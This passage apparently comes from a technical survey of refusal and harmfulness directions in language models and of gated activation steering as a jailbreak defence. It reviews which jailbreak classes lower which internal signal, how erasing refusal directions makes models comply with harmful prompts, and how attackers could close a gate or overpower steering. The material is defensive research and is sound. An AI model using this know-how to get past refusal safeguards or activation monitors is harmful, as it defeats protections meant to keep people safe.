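In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine similarity between activations and the refusal direction was 0.57 for refused prompts and −0.14 for accepted prompts.

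Adding either direction to harmless prompts can cause refusals. The harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on Llama 2 and Qwen2, perhaps because a signal of harm isn't always enough to make a model refuse. Since both directions can cause refusals, the refusal rate alone can't show that they do different things.

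Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which perceiving harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. They append a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A vector that makes a harmless request seem harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas one that only pushes the model towards refusing should leave it at "No".

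On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", so that vector did affect the answers. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar with other wordings of the question and on Llama 3.

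Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question, but they added the refusal direction to all tokens, including the question and the template, because it had almost no effect when added to the request alone. The two interventions therefore differed in token position as well as direction, which complicates the comparison. Pushing the model towards "No" at the very end of the prompt could hide a change in how the model represents the request.

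In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed part of this problem by extracting directions at several tokens and adding them all at the same position, before the question. The direction from the last instruction token changed the answer most often on both Qwen2 and Llama 3. This supports the claim that this direction carries harmfulness, but it is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, which may not work at that position.

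### Latent Guard

If the harmfulness signal remains when refusal fails, it should make a good detector. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It computes a score like s(h) at the last instruction token in every layer and classifies the prompt as harmful if the average across layers is positive. Latent Guard does not steer the model, but a developer could use the same score as a gate to decide when to steer.

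The table compares Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the percentage for Llama Guard 3.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks by adversarial suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
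| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks by prompting template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Plain harmful prompts the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless prompts the model refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

The three jailbreak rows include only prompts that got past the model's own refusal, so their miss rates matter most for a gate. Latent Guard missed at most 9% of suffix attacks. Its miss rate for persuasion, which rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal, ranged from 25% on Qwen2 to 58.4% on Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion sometimes makes the harmfulness score negative, while suffixes and prompting templates mainly lower the refusal score. Qwen2 is an exception to this pattern, because Latent Guard missed 46.5% of the prompting templates there.

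The detector did worse on prompts unlike its examples. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, it caught 34.0% of unsafe messages with Qwen2 and 31.7% with Llama 3, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. With Llama 2 it caught 72.7%, but it also flagged nearly two thirds of the safe messages. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught between 20.0% and 50.9% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding around 50 harmful examples from the category being tested raised this to between 83.3% and 94.7%. Those figures cover only harmful texts, so they don't show whether the improved detector also flags more harmless ones.

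The transfer may be poor partly because harmfulness isn't a single direction either. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence has an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for other categories of harm, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted this harmfulness direction from prompts in the same category, the model judged all of them harmless. It judged only 32% harmless when they subtracted the direction for political campaigning instead, and 52% when they subtracted the average direction over all categories. A gate that measures one averaged harmfulness direction could therefore work well for some kinds of harm and badly for others.

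Zhao and colleagues attacked models' weights by fine-tuning them on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer other harmful requests too, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed.

### What three classes of jailbreak lower

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions under attack on newer models, to prepare for a fine-tuning method that trains the two to activate together. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and extracted both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the tokens Zhao and colleagues had used.

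How far apart the directions are depends on the layer. On Llama, which has 32 layers, their cosine similarity peaks near layer 12 and is lowest between about layers 20 and 28. On Qwen, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rises sharply only at the end.

Chua and colleagues then took successful jailbreaks of three classes and compared their scores at layer 27 with those of plain harmful and benign prompts. On Llama, the classes lowered different signals:

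- Persona prompts, which assign the model a character to play, lowered the refusal score and left the harmfulness score high.
- Semantic rewriting, which rephrases the request to look legitimate, pushed the harmfulness score below zero and left the refusal score high.
- Code-based obfuscation, which hides the request in a programming task, lowered both scores to about the level of benign prompts.

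The results for rewriting and persuasion are consistent, since persuasion is a form of rewriting and was the class that most often lowered the harmfulness score in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Chua and colleagues left out adversarial suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them. Given the Latent Guard results, suffixes probably belong with the persona prompts, since they lower the refusal signal but mostly preserve the harmfulness signal.

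The pattern is less clear on Qwen. Code-based obfuscation again looked benign, but persona prompts and rewritten requests kept moderate to high scores on both directions in the main comparison. Elsewhere, Chua and colleagues report that rewriting made the harmfulness score negative on Qwen as well. The discrepancy may arise because one result uses differences from a baseline and the other uses raw cosines.

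The signals partly return once the model starts writing. Chua and colleagues extracted two more directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. The harmfulness direction contrasts harmful replies with benign ones, and the refusal direction contrasts refusals with harmful replies. Replies to persona prompts and rewritten requests scored high on both, close to replies to plain harmful prompts. Replies to code-based obfuscation scored only moderately above benign replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm while producing it, but too late to change the reply.

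The size of this recovery is uncertain because each class was measured at its peak token, which makes the recovery look larger than it would at a typical token. A gate that rechecks during the reply would have to detect the rise without knowing where the peak will be.

They repeated their analysis of the directions, but not of the attacks, on Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 models. Harmfulness and refusal separated during the reply in all five model families. Before the reply, the separation was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weakest in Mistral and Qwen, so a builder can't assume that two directions taken from the prompt will differ enough to be useful on a new model.

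### What each gate would miss

The Llama results lead to a simple prediction for a gate that opens when a prompt scores high on one of the two directions.

| Class of jailbreak | Harmfulness score | Refusal score | Gate on refusal | Gate on harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | Misses it | Detects it |
| Semantic rewriting | Low | High | Detects it | Misses it |
| Code-based obfuscation | Low | Low | Misses it | Misses it |

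Persona prompts are the clearest example of coupled failure because the low refusal score both stops the model from refusing and keeps a gate on the refusal direction from triggering. Replacing that gate with one that measures harmfulness would solve this problem, but the new gate would miss rewritten requests, which the original gate detected.

Opening the gate when *either* score is high would cover both of these classes but cause more false alarms. If each condition wrongly opens the gate on 2% of harmless prompts, the combined gate opens on 2% to 4% of them, depending on how much the errors overlap. Code-based obfuscation would still get through, because neither score distinguishes it from a benign prompt before the reply begins.

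These predictions use average scores, and individual prompts vary. Latent Guard caught 41.6% to 75.0% of persuasion jailbreaks even though persuasion tends to lower harmfulness scores, and it missed almost half of the prompting templates on Qwen2. A gate with its threshold just above the benign average would catch some prompts even when their scores have fallen far.

Chua and colleagues also report results for CAST, but not a clear test of these predictions. They describe a refusal vector, its layers and its strength, but no condition vector or threshold. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST reduced the average harmfulness of replies to rewritten requests from 0.470 to 0.373, on a scale from 0 to 1, and had almost no effect on code-based obfuscation (0.350 to 0.343). Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 10.9% to 28.3%, which would fit steering that was switched on for many or all prompts. The weak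 result therefore can't be attributed to a gate that stayed closed.

### Whether the labels are earned

Researchers extract the "harmfulness direction" and the "refusal direction" from essentially the same contrast, between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers. The two extractions differ only in the token whose activations they use, although the names suggest that researchers varied harmfulness for one and refusal for the other.

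A short calculation shows what this contrast contains. Sort prompts into four groups by whether they are harmful (H) or harmless (L), and whether the model refuses (R) or answers (A). At a given layer and token, the average effect of harmfulness, with the model's response held fixed, is

D(harm) = ½[μ(HR) − μ(LR)] + ½[μ(HA) − μ(LA)]

and the average effect of refusal, with harmfulness held fixed, is

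D(refusal) = ½[μ(HR) − μ(HA)] + ½[μ(LR) − μ(LA)]

Adding the two gives

D(harm) + D(refusal) = μ(HR) − μ(LA)

which is the usual difference of means. The standard recipe therefore always returns the sum of the two effects. Moving to another token can change the proportions, and the labels are accurate to the extent that one effect dominates at each token.

Zhao and colleagues provide evidence for this, because their exceptions are accepted harmful prompts (HA) and refused harmless prompts (LR), which the standard contrast leaves out. They also cite a consistent finding by Siu and colleagues that μ(HR) − μ(LR), the difference between refused harmful and refused harmless prompts at the last template token, may not produce refusals effectively. The model refuses both groups, so the difference between them should contain little of whatever makes it refuse.

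One of the eleven refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* comes from XSTest and contrasts harmless prompts that sound alarming with ordinary harmless prompts. Neither set asks for anything harmful, so actual harm can't explain why this direction has a cosine of 0.715 with the direction for requests to help with crimes. The shared part could be refusal, as the label implies, but it could also be alarming vocabulary, which appears in both the alarming XSTest prompts and the crime requests.

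In *HARC*, rewritten requests kept a high refusal score at layer 27, but the model answered them anyway. This is harder to reconcile with the labels, because the model should have refused if the score measured an impending refusal. The choice of layer may explain this. Arditi and colleagues selected their refusal direction by its effect on refusals, whereas Chua and colleagues chose late layers because the directions are well separated there. Activation along the refusal direction at layer 27 may have little effect on whether the model refuses. If so, a gate on that direction might still detect rewritten requests, but adding more of the direction at that layer might not produce a refusal.

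The harmfulness label has a similar problem. Chua and colleagues found that rewriting requests made the harmfulness score negative at nearly every layer, and that the effect was among the strongest in layers 0 to 4. Layers this early have processed little beyond the words of the prompt, so a strong effect there suggests that the direction partly measures how a request is phrased, which is easy to change without changing what it asks for. Chua and colleagues suggest that rewritten requests score low because they resemble educational content.

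With enough prompts in all four groups, a builder could estimate D(harm) and D(refusal) directly. This is feasible, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used a test set with 50 prompts in each group. Both estimates would still need a causal test, because harmless prompts that models refuse will also differ from other prompts in wording.

### How many refusal directions there are

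*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* disputes the assumption so far that refusal is one thing, even where harmfulness is not. It extracts a direction for each of eleven kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of crime and hate speech, responses to incomplete questions, and responses to requests that treat the model as a person. All eleven directions are taken at the template token just before the reply, in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

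Some of these directions are nearly the same, such as those for hate speech and help with crimes, which have a cosine similarity of 0.917. Others are almost unrelated, such as those for general safety refusals and incomplete questions, at 0.127. Part of the spread comes from the data, since two directions for unsafe requests drawn from different datasets have a cosine similarity of only 0.663.

Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects when added. On Gemma, strong steering along any of them raised refusals to 98–100% on harmful prompts and at least 88% on harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. It briefly expressed confusion when steered along the direction from incomplete questions, and raised moral objections when steered along those from crime and hate speech.

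An analysis with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of learned components, suggests a possible reason. For each of the eleven kinds, the study listed the 1,000 components that best distinguished refusals from other responses. At the middle of the three Gemma layers it examined, 517 components appeared on all eleven lists. The directions may therefore be different mixtures that share a core of components, in which case adding any one of them would activate that core.

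Erasing directions gave less uniform results. On Gemma, erasing the direction for crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics cut refusals of harmful test prompts from 50% to zero. On Llama, no single erasure cut them below 35%. The study suggests that Llama has redundant routes to refusal, which would weaken the premise that the model's own refusal depends on r.

Other work on the same Llama model found conflicting evidence. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful prompts into 13 languages besides English and erased refusal directions extracted from Chinese, German or Thai. Llama 3.1 8B then complied with roughly 90% or more of the harmful prompts in nearly every language. They had searched across layers and final tokens for the vector whose erasure reduced refusal most, whereas *There Is More to Refusal in Large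 Language Models* used a fixed token and a middle layer. Llama's apparent redundancy may therefore come from extracting the direction at a poorly chosen layer or token.

The best layer and token for finding the refusal direction can differ even between models with the same training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined twelve models that differed only in their random starting points. Erasing each model's own refusal direction, at its own best layer and token, doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests. But the most widely successful choice of layer and token passed the selection tests in only five of the twelve models. A builder who copies a layer and token from a published paper could therefore measure something other than refusal.

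Wang and colleagues also show that a prompt's score along the refusal direction can fall while the direction stays the same. The refusal directions they extracted from different languages were roughly parallel, yet Llama complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in the language where it complied most. In many of the other languages, the activations of harmful and harmless prompts were closer together than in English, so the refusal signal was weaker. These measurements come from the tokens after the instruction, so they don't show whether the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction also weakens. If it does, translation lowers both signals, as code-based obfuscation does, and a gate on either direction would miss translated harmful prompts.

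In conditional steering, the choice among the eleven refusal directions matters more for the gate than for the refusal vector. Adding any of them produces refusals, so any of them could serve as the vector. But two directions with a cosine of 0.127 can give the same prompt very different scores, so a gate built from one kind of refusal could stay closed on a prompt that would open a gate built from another.

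## Why orthogonal directions can still fail together

A builder who wants to avoid a shared direction could choose a condition vector at right angles to the refusal direction. An input could then lower one score and leave the other alone. But this doesn't mean that real inputs will do so, and it is easy to confuse three claims about the two vectors:

- They have a small cosine. This compares two lists of numbers and involves no prompts.
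- They are causally independent, so changing the score on one leaves the other score and its effects unchanged throughout the model.
- They fail independently, so the gate misses prompts that the model fails to refuse no more often than it misses other harmful prompts.

The defence needs independent failure, but the cosine is by far the easiest of these to check.

### What a small cosine means

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two vectors are close to orthogonal. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 to 0.020 for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the average cosine of about 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues measured between harmfulness and refusal is small, but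 more than six standard deviations from the zero expected by chance.

Vectors with low cosine similarity can still work through the same parts of a model. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, Cheng and colleagues made three refusal vectors for the same layer, one by difference of means and two by training. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they traced a circuit, the connections between model components that carry the steering effect to the output. The circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10% of the effect.

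One reason orthogonal directions can fail together is that much of a steering vector may have no effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that when a random vector is added at right angles to a steering vector, 86% to 94% of the addition falls in directions that don't affect the output, and the rest has no consistent effect. The steering therefore works almost as before, even if the added vector is about as long as the original.

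A builder can easily lower the cosine between a defence's condition vector and its refusal vector without making the defence any less coupled. Suppose both vectors are r̂. If the builder adds a random vector of equal length, orthogonal to r̂, to the refusal vector, the cosine falls from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. But the gate still measures r̂, and the steering still works mainly through r̂.

The cosine between two directions does give some indication of whether they will interfere. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) steered models towards both a language and a behaviour, such as conciseness. Adding the behaviour vector tended to damage the language steering more when the cosine between the two vectors was further from zero. But that study added both vectors to the model, whereas a gated defence measures the activation along one direction and adds the other.

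### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found refusal directions that are exactly orthogonal. They searched for directions by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal more likely, and erasing it had to make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its replies to harmless ones.

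They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Starting from N mutually orthogonal unit vectors b₁ to b_N, they considered every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with all λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

These mixtures form a cone, and the search adjusts the b vectors until every direction in the cone meets both requirements. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it and measured how often the model gave harmful replies with each one erased. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and did so faster in smaller Qwen models.

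A builder could therefore use b₁ as the condition vector and b₂ as the refusal vector. Their cosine would be exactly 0, yet the model's own refusal would depend on both, since erasing either one weakens it. An input that lowered the score on b₁ could then close the gate and weaken the model's own refusal, just as it could with a shared direction. (The search selects directions for their effect on refusal, so the builder would also have to check that b₁ separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.)

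### Causal independence

Within a single layer, orthogonality does guarantee a kind of independence. Erasing a unit vector v from an activation x changes the score on r to

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x)

If r·v is 0, the last term disappears and the score on r stays the same. But later layers take the whole activation as input and can turn a signal along v into a signal along r. Suppose an activation scores 6 on v and 2 on r, and the next layer adds half of the score on v to the score on r. The score on r becomes 5. If v is erased first, the score on r stays at 2, even though the two vectors are orthogonal.

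Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the usual difference-of-means direction, erased one of the two, and measured how strongly the activations still pointed along the other. They took this measurement in every layer, at the last token of 128 harmful instructions. Erasing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

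Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found similar interactions in Llama 3 8B. They separated the change in the model's activations from safety fine-tuning into orthogonal directions. One dominant direction governs refusal, and smaller ones represent features such as role-playing and hypothetical narrative. The smaller directions can strengthen or suppress the dominant one even though they are orthogonal to it. Persona prompts might lower the refusal score through such suppression.

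Because orthogonality is too weak a test, Wollschläger and colleagues define a stricter one, called representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with μ erased, λ)

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, μ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with λ erased, μ)

Here "erased" means erased at every layer up to and including l, so the test includes effects that build up across those layers. Erasing either direction must leave the score on the other unchanged. In the example with scores of 6 and 2, erasing v changes the score on r, so the pair fails the test even if erasing r doesn't change the score on v.

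To find independent directions, they added a penalty to the search equal to the average squared change in these cosines over the first 90% of layers. On Gemma 2 2B, the resulting direction and the difference of means barely affected each other. They then searched for more directions, requiring each to be independent of all earlier ones. The later directions affected refusal less, but still clearly more than random vectors did.

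If these directions belong to separate mechanisms, erasing several should weaken refusal more than erasing one, and on Gemma 2 2B it did. With four or more erased, the model gave harmful replies more often than with the difference-of-means direction erased. Erasing several difference-of-means vectors from different layers did not produce this increase. This is good evidence for separate mechanisms, but it is limited because all the directions came from a search with the same target replies.

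### Independent failure on real inputs

Representational independence concerns what happens when someone edits the activations. A jailbreak instead changes the prompt. Because both scores depend on the prompt, a jailbreak can lower both without either affecting the other. For example, code-based obfuscation lowered both scores in the measurements by Chua and colleagues.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) show how a separation that holds on plain prompts can fail on jailbreaks. They wanted models to stop refusing harmless questions that sound alarming, while still refusing harmful ones. One method they tested extracts one direction for these mistaken refusals and another for justified refusals. It makes the first direction orthogonal to the second by subtracting its component along the second, then erases the resulting direction from the model's activations.

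On plain harmful prompts, the method worked as intended. Safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by between −0.03 and +0.05 across four models. Goyal and Daumé then added jailbreak text to the harmful prompts, and safety fell on every model:

| Model | Safety under jailbreaks, unsteered | Change after erasing the orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | −0.12 |
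| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.60 | −0.10 |

Orthogonality may have helped a little. Steering with an ordinary difference of means, which doesn't enforce orthogonality, lowered safety under jailbreaks by 0.15 to 0.28 on the same models, more than the orthogonal method did on each one. But the methods also differ in other ways, since one adds a vector and the other erases one.

Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in layer 20 of the Qwen model, where adding jailbreak text to harmful prompts moved their last-token activations much closer to those of harmless prompts. A shift like this could lower the score on any direction found by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it could affect two such directions even if they are orthogonal.

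### A calculation with two scores

Extending the earlier example shows how much protection a separate gate could add. In that example, a plain harmful prompt scores 8 on refusal, the model refuses on its own at 6 or above, and the shared gate opens at 4 or above. Suppose the gate instead uses a separate score, with the same threshold, on which the plain prompt also gets 8. To get through with the gate closed, a rewritten prompt must lower the refusal score by more than 2 and the gate score by more than 4.

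Suppose the input is a vector and each score responds linearly to a small change δ in it. Let g be the sensitivity of the refusal score, meaning the direction of input change that raises that score fastest, and let k be the sensitivity of the gate score. Both have unit length, so a change of size 1 can move either score by at most 1. Let ρ = g·k be the cosine of the angle between them.

This is a different quantity from the cosine between the refusal direction r̂ and the condition vector ĉ. If both scores come from the same layer and token, and the matrix J converts a small change in the input into a change in the activation, then the sensitivities point along Jᵀr̂ and Jᵀĉ. Their cosine is

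ρ = r̂ᵀMĉ / √(r̂ᵀMr̂ · ĉᵀMĉ), where M = JJᵀ

If M is a multiple of the identity matrix, ρ equals the cosine between the vectors. Otherwise the two can be very different. For example, if r̂ᵀMr̂ and ĉᵀMĉ are both 1 and r̂ᵀMĉ is 0.5, then ρ is 0.5 even when r̂ and ĉ are orthogonal.

To lower the refusal score by exactly a and the gate score by exactly b, the smallest change has the form δ = −(pg + qk), where

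p + ρq = a and ρp + q = b

Solving for p and q gives

p = (a − ρb)/(1 − ρ²) and q = (b − ρa)/(1 − ρ²)

and the size of the change is

‖δ‖ = √(pa + qb) = √((a² + b² − 2ρab)/(1 − ρ²))

With a = 2 and b = 4, p reaches zero at ρ = 0.5. Above that, p is negative, so the change would have to push the refusal score back up to keep it from falling by more than 2. An attacker has no reason to do this, because lowering the gate score by 4 already lowers the refusal score by 4ρ, which is at least 2. A change of total size 4 is therefore enough.

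An attacker can also leave the gate open and overpower the steering. The steering adds a fixed 5 to the refusal score, so the model still answers if the score is below 1 before steering. To get it there, the attacker must lower the score by just over 7.

| Design or route | Size of change needed |
|---|---|
| Shared gate | 4 |
| Separate gate, ρ = 0.5 or more | 4 |
| Separate gate, ρ = 0 | √20, about 4.5 |
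| Separate gate, ρ = −0.5 | about 6.1 |
| Overpowering the steering with the gate open | 7 |

At ρ = 0, the separate gate increases the change needed to defeat refusal by only 12%. Closing the gate takes a change of 4 in either design, and the extra change of 2 to the refusal score adds little to the total because it is at right angles to the first. Protection improves substantially only when ρ is negative, so that lowering one score raises the other. Even then, the change needed cannot exceed 7, because below about ρ = −0.62 overpowering the steering takes a smaller change than closing the gate. Stronger steering would raise this limit.

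Other design choices can matter more than the angle. Lowering the shared gate's threshold from 4 to 2 would raise the input change needed to turn it off from 4 to 6, at the risk of more false alarms. The assumption of equal sensitivity matters too. If the separate gate's score moved only half as far for the same change in the input, lowering it by 4 would take an input change of 8, and overpowering the steering would take a smaller change. So it would help most to find a condition score that is hard to lower without changing what the prompt asks for.

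### What the linear calculation leaves out

Text changes in whole tokens, so an attacker can't take an arbitrarily small step in the best direction. The rewritten prompt must also keep its meaning, which rules out many changes that the formula allows, so lowering both scores could take a much larger change than the formula gives. Many attackers reuse a jailbreak that has worked before instead of looking for the smallest change. Their success depends on how that jailbreak changes both scores, which ρ at the original prompt may not predict well.

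The sensitivities can also change with the input. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), a study of image classifiers, the cosine between two defences' sensitivities to the input almost perfectly predicted whether an altered image that fooled one would fool the other. This supports using ρ, at least for small changes to images. But *TRS* (2021), which also studies image classifiers, proves that orthogonal sensitivities alone do not ensure that few attacks defeat both models. The models must also be smooth, meaning that their sensitivities change little between nearby inputs.

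*TRS* tested this with groups of models that classify handwritten digits. A group trained only to have orthogonal sensitivities kept 66.2% accuracy against an attack that alters the image in one step, but 0.4% against a 50-step attack with the same limit on the total change. A group also trained for smoothness kept 95.6% and 93.3%, respectively. Orthogonality at the starting point therefore protected against one step but not against many. A language model's scores could be vulnerable in the same way, though these percentages shouldn't be applied to language models.

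Attackers with full access to a model have evaded monitors that read its activations. Wollschläger and colleagues also found inputs that lower the activation along even a representationally independent direction.

### How to measure coupling

The most direct test applies the earlier four-way count to jailbreaks and compares the gate's miss rate on prompts that the unsteered model answers with its miss rate on prompts that the model refuses. Suppose the unsteered model answers 40 of 100 jailbreaks, and the gate misses 20 of those 40 but only 6 of the other 60. The gate then misses 50% of the jailbreaks that require steering and 10% of those the model would refuse anyway.

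The next step is to force the gate open on the 40 prompts that the model answered, using the same steering strength as in the finished defence. Suppose the model now refuses 15 of the 20 that the gate missed and 18 of the 20 that it detected. In normal use, 22 of the 100 attacks would then succeed, 20 because the gate misses them and 2 because the steering is too weak. A perfect gate would stop 15 of these 22, and the other 7 would require stronger steering or a different response. Replies that steering has garbled need their own category, because counting them as refusals or as compliance would distort the result.

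*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* ran something close to this test, because the unsteered model answered half of its harmful test prompts. Several of the paper's directions made Gemma refuse all the harmful prompts. On Qwen 7B, however, steering along the direction from incomplete questions left the refusal rate on harmful prompts at 50%, the same as without steering. A builder who used that vector could have a gate that detects harmful prompts perfectly and still get no additional refusals of them.

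A small sample can be too small to show whether two miss rates differ. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an uncertain proportion, is 35% to 65% for 20 misses in 40 prompts and 5% to 20% for 6 misses in 60, so these rates clearly differ. With only 25 jailbreaks, 5 misses in 10 and 2 misses in 15 would give intervals of 24% to 76% and 4% to 38%, which overlap too much to tell. Even if the gate misses none of 30 prompts, its true miss rate could be about 10%.

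These intervals assume that every prompt is an independent trial, but prompts made from the same jailbreak usually aren't. Goyal and Daumé, for example, made 2,500 prompts by combining 100 harmful requests with only 25 jailbreak texts, so their test covers a wider range of requests than of jailbreaks. An interval meant to cover new jailbreaks should come from resampling whole jailbreak texts, which would usually make it much wider.

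Evaluations should also report results separately for each class of jailbreak, because pooling classes can make independent failures look coupled. Suppose the model and the gate each fail on 80 of 100 attacks in one class and on 10 of 100 in another, and that their failures are independent within each class. Both then fail on 64 attacks in the first class and 1 in the second, for a total of 65. Across the pooled attacks, each fails on 90 of 200, so independence would predict only about 40 joint failures. The pooled figure correctly describes the risk from this mixture of attacks, but it isn't evidence that the failures are coupled within either class.

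Erasing each direction in turn tests for a causal link between them. Erasing r shows whether the gate's score and miss rate change. Erasing the condition vector c shows whether the activations still point as strongly along r and whether the unsteered model refuses as often. Erasing random directions gives a baseline for the damage any erasure would do. The erasure of r has to include the layers before the gate as well, since a change made after the gate has been checked can't affect it.

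A builder can measure these effects inside the model as well as in its replies. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) does this to choose refusal directions. It erases a candidate direction from the model's activations on harmful prompts, then checks whether the later activations resemble those for harmless prompts. The comparison uses the 10% of layers where the two kinds of prompt normally differ most. This method doesn't rely on particular phrases to recognise a refusal, which is useful because a model can refuse in unexpected words.

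If erasing c weakens refusal but erasing r leaves the gate's score unchanged, the model's refusal probably depends on c and not the other way round. The pair would fail the test for representational independence, but the gate could still be useful because it would detect prompts that interfere only with the later step from c to refusal. A prompt that lowers c itself would still lower the gate's score and weaken refusal.

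## Reading the condition at an earlier layer

A builder can also separate the gate from the refusal vector by depth, reading the condition at an early layer and adding the vector at later ones, as published CAST does. Each later activation still contains the earlier one, so the amount of protection depends on what the layers in between contribute.

### Why the gate reads first

A transformer computes its layers in order, so a gate that reads the activation at layer 20 cannot change what the model has already computed at layer 15 for that token. To act in the same pass, the gate must read no later than the first layer where the code adds the refusal vector.

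The condition can be read at the same layer that is steered, since the code can check an activation before adding to it. *GAPS* gates and steers at a single layer to reduce toxic text. Conditional steering beat unconditional steering at both layer 15 and layer 18, so a gate can work without reading from an earlier layer, though these tests involved no jailbreaks.

The condition has to be read early only if the model is steered in the same pass. The code can instead run each prompt unsteered, read the condition at any layer, and rerun only the flagged prompts with steering. The gate can also trigger a fixed refusal message instead of steering, and the condition can then be read at the last layer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* found that its gated steering did no better than a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector.

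A gate placed after the steering has a different problem. Write h(l) for the activation at an early layer l, h(m) for the activation at a later layer m, and a for everything the layers in between add. The score on a direction u at the later layer is

u·h(m) = u·h(l) + u·a

If the code adds αv between the two layers, the later score also gains α(u·v), plus any change the addition causes through the remaining layers. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) makes the general point that a builder who steers at one layer must account for the change before steering at the next. *Steering Awareness* (2025) followed injected vectors for 18 concepts from layer 28 to layer 41. The changes they caused turned steadily towards one common direction, which served to detect the injection.

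A gate that reads downstream of the steering partly measures the vector that the steering added. If the gate rechecks at every token, a single false alarm could keep it open. Vauban's default, which checks and steers at every layer, may be prone to this.

### The layers CAST uses

Lee and colleagues list the layers for each model. These are the settings for the harmfulness condition:

| Model | Number of layers | Condition read at | Refusal vector added at | Gap to first steered layer |
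|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 24 | 8 | 10–20 | 2 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 24 | 15 | 17–22 | 2 |
| OLMo SFT | 32 | 8 | 12–15, then every second layer from 16 to 28 | 4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 32 | 8 | 15–31 | 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 32 | 7 | 15 and 17–24 | 8 |
| Zephyr Beta | 32 | 2 | Every second layer from 10 to 28 | 8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 63 | 7 | 36–61 | 29 |

They chose the two sides separately. They picked the steered layers and the strength by hand, and left the reading layer to the grid search, which maximised the F1 score:

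F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of prompts opening the gate that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful prompts that open it. The search computed both on the plain training prompts. Lee and colleagues limited the search to the first half of the layers based on their experience with the method, although Danube's layer 15 of 24 lies outside that half.

This procedure doesn't select for distance from the steered layers or resistance to jailbreaks, so the gap is a by-product. In their reimplementation, Canesse and colleagues also steered only at layers after the reading layer and chose the gate using validation prompts.

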